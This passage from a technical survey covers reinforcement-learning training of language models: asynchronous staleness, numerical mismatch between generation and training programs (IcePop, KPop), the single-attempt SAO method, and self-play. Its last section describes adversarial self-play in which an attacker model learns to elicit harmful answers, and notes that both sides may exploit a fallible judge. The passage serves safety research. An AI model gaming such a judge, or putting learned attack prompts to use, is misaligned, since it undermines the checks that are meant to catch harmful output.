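| 16 | 382,000 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 397,000 | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With a limit of 8, the decoupled objective loses one point, whereas standard PPO loses more than six. But a limit of 2 already provides nearly all the gain in speed, and raising it to 8 adds only 4%. Fu and colleagues recommend a generous limit because a few extremely long answers can otherwise delay generation. This should matter more for agents, whose attempts vary more in length, but the experiments covered only single answers to mathematics and coding problems.

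Standard PPO did worse at a limit of 4 than at 8 or 16, which suggests that individual runs can fail partly by chance. In a smaller test on eight GPUs, decoupled PPO scored between 29.9 and 34.1 at every limit from 0 to 16, with no clear trend.

AReaL tolerated data up to eight versions old, but data about eight versions old significantly slowed learning in OpenAI Five. These counts are not directly comparable, because an AReaL version lasts four gradient steps and an OpenAI Five version lasted 32, which makes eight versions 32 steps in one system and 256 in the other. AReaL's delay was still a larger share of training, at 3% of its 250-version mathematics runs, compared with about 0.004% of OpenAI Five's seven million steps. However, AReaL's figure is an upper limit, whereas the Dota experiment delayed all the data, and the Dota team used standard clipping. The damage depends on how much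 the policy changes between producing the data and learning from it, which a version count does not measure.

Even within one system, a single measure of staleness doesn't show where the delay arises. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the delay into time spent generating and time spent waiting. If the model starts an answer at version 10, finishes it at version 13 and trains on it at version 15, generation accounts for three versions and waiting for two. The paper's method sets how much data to reject based on how full the waiting pool is, then selects which answers to reject by their effective staleness. On mathematics tasks, this improved validation results over unfiltered asynchronous training while keeping most of the time that asynchronous training saves.

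Another option is to keep the delay short enough that the algorithm needs no change. In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each generator finishes its current minibatch before it loads new parameters, so no answer mixes output from different parameter versions and the system can use GRPO unmodified. The paper does not claim that this works at the longer delays AReaL can handle.

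### When two programs disagree about the same model

Recorded probabilities can be wrong even when the data is completely fresh. Most systems generate text with one program built for fast output and compute gradients with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these programs can give different probabilities for the same token from the same parameters because they use different low-level routines and numerical precision, and add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

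The problem is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can make the router choose different subnetworks, which makes the outputs diverge much further. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) points out that stale parameters can also change the routing, which makes the two sources of error hard to separate. At Ant Group, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the disagreement was larger for later tokens in a long answer and grew during training.

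*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) used a setting in which the training and inference probabilities matched exactly. Comparisons with that setting showed that small disagreements about individual tokens can by themselves cause training to collapse, even without stale data.

Ant Group's remedy, IcePop, multiplies each token's term in GRPO's clipped objective by

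$$M(k) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } 0.5 \le k \le 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad k = \frac{m}{q}$$

where the training program computes m and the generation program computes q, both from the parameters that produced the answer. This is the correction factor from decoupled PPO with the extreme values removed. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the generation program gives it 0.001, k is 10 and the token drops out of the update. Tencent's dual-clip PPO removed the gradient only from bad actions with large ratios, but IcePop's mask applies at both ends of the range and to good and bad tokens alike.

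*Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes how Ant Group used IcePop to train Ring-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, of which about 50 billion are active for each token. Under ordinary GRPO, gradient size and the mismatch between the programs both rose rapidly, but IcePop kept them under control. On a smaller model, IcePop also outperformed a method that corrects for the mismatch without discarding tokens. The INTELLECT-3 team also found masking at both ends critical, because the mismatch could crash a run several days into training. They discarded an entire attempt if any token's ratio fell below 0.00001.

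Masking doesn't remove the numerical differences between the programs, and the Ring-1T report describes those that remain as a latent source of instability. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), also at Ant Group, later saw the gap between the programs keep widening while IcePop masked fewer tokens. They attribute this to IcePop's fixed range for the probability ratio, which is the same for rare and common tokens. A token whose probability is 0.001 in one program and 0.0055 in the other has a ratio of 5.5, so IcePop masks it, although the difference hardly affects the distribution. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.95, the ratio is only 1.9, so IcePop keeps the token. Their replacement, KPop, measures the KL divergence between the two programs' predictions, counting only whether the next token is this one or any other. By that measure, the second disagreement is more than 100 times as large as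 the first.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) describes the mismatch between the programs as a failure of optimisation that develops during training and is closely tied to gradient noise, not mainly as a numerical fault. Its remedy lowers the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer, which it identifies as an early warning of collapse. This stabilised training and reduced the mismatch.

The two explanations are compatible. The Ring-1T report proves that, under certain conditions, the disagreement δ grows from one step to the next by at least

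$$\delta_{t+1} \ge \left(1 + \frac{c\,\mu}{2}\right)\delta_t$$

where μ is the step size and c is a positive constant. Numerical differences supply the initial error, and a smaller step size lowers this minimum rate of growth.

### One attempt per task, with a critic

GRPO is poorly suited to asynchronous training because it needs a group of attempts at the same task. If seven attempts finish in five minutes and the eighth takes fifty, the first seven grow stale in the meantime. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SAO, a method that makes only one attempt at each task and trains on it as soon as possible. SAO brings back the critic because it has no group average to compare the attempt with.

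SAO also simplifies the ratios. The parameters may change many times during one long attempt, and keeping every version to recompute its probabilities would be impractical. So Hou and colleagues use a single ratio, the current policy's probability divided by the one that the generation program recorded, to cover both staleness and mismatch. They discard any token whose ratio is outside a fixed range, 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and 0.2 to 4 for coding. Using a single ratio gives up the separation that decoupled PPO introduced and accepts some bias to make the system simpler.

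Most of the other changes concern the critic:

- The critic gets two updates for every policy update, so that it can keep up with the policy.
- Its attention layers, which caused most of the instability in its training, stay frozen.
- It trains in advance on a large set of attempts.
- The advantage calculation skips text that the model did not write.

The last change matters because an agent's record alternates between its own commands and the environment's output. After a command, the environment might return 2,000 tokens of test results. Ordinary GAE would compare the critic's predictions from token to token all the way through them. SAO instead connects the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next:

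$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{first token of next action}) - V(\text{last token of this action})$$

Any change in the critic's prediction caused by the test results then counts toward the command that produced them.

SAO uses VAPO's length-dependent λ with α = 1.5, so even the first token of a long attempt receives about half the weight of the final reward directly. Hou and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters on batches of 128 attempts. Each GRPO batch was the same size but contained eight attempts at each of 16 problems. In the mathematics experiments, the model could run Python code:

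| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

Masking contributed more than the critic. It added 8 to 16 points to GRPO's scores, and the rest of SAO added about 4 more on every test. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and the table gives its last scores before the collapse. VAPO, which has a critic but no masking of this kind, collapsed after about 90 steps. SAO and the masked version of GRPO performed similarly until about step 400, after which SAO did better. SAO solved 29.8% of software problems from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.0% for masked GRPO and 23.0% for the starting model.

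Good results still depended on a good critic. When Hou and colleagues replaced it with the average of the eight most recent rewards for each problem, the model scored 79.8 on AIME, no better than before training. Updating the critic once instead of twice lowered the score from 97.3 to 95.0, and training all its layers lowered it to 90.6. They also tried giving every token in a turn the same advantage. After 400 steps, the better of two such versions scored 87.3, compared with 89.8 when each token had a separate advantage.

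A lightly used critic did better at a batch size of 128, which agrees with what Wei and colleagues found on terminal tasks. The SAO results come from one model size, and averaging repeated evaluations does not show how much results would differ between training runs. But SAO has also worked in practice, as the Chinese company Z.ai used it to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

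Training on single attempts also lets a model learn from live users and in other settings where the same situation can't be repeated eight times. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed twice without warning. After each change, the policy recovered faster with the critic than with an average of the last 128 rewards, which still reflected the old preference for a while.

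### Self-play between language models

A self-play opponent gets harder to beat as the policy improves, while a fixed set of mathematics or coding problems stays the same. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a language model by having it play multi-turn text games against itself, such as tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker. The rules determine the winner, so training needs neither human judgments nor a reward model.

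SPIRAL uses a form of REINFORCE rather than PPO, and subtracts from each reward a running average kept separately for each role in each game. If the first player wins 70% of the time, and a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the averages are +0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. A win by the first player then has an advantage of +0.6, and a win by the second has an advantage of +1.4. With a shared average of zero, both would count as +1, and training would reward the model partly for moving first.

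Models trained on these games also improved on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The hide-and-seek agents' skills had helped them little on new tasks, but those agents had learned everything from the game. A pretrained language model can already do some mathematics, and games may strengthen habits that are also useful there, such as working through every case before deciding.

Self-play can also be used for safety training. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker learns to write prompts that provoke harmful answers while a defender learns to respond safely. Developers usually find a model's weaknesses first and then train the model against them. The paper reports that training both sides together produced more diverse attacks and a model more robust to adversarial prompts.

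Game rules cannot determine whether an answer is harmful, so this method still depends on a fallible judge, and both sides may learn to exploit its mistakes. The defender also practises only against attacks the attacker discovers, the same limitation that let visitors beat OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot.
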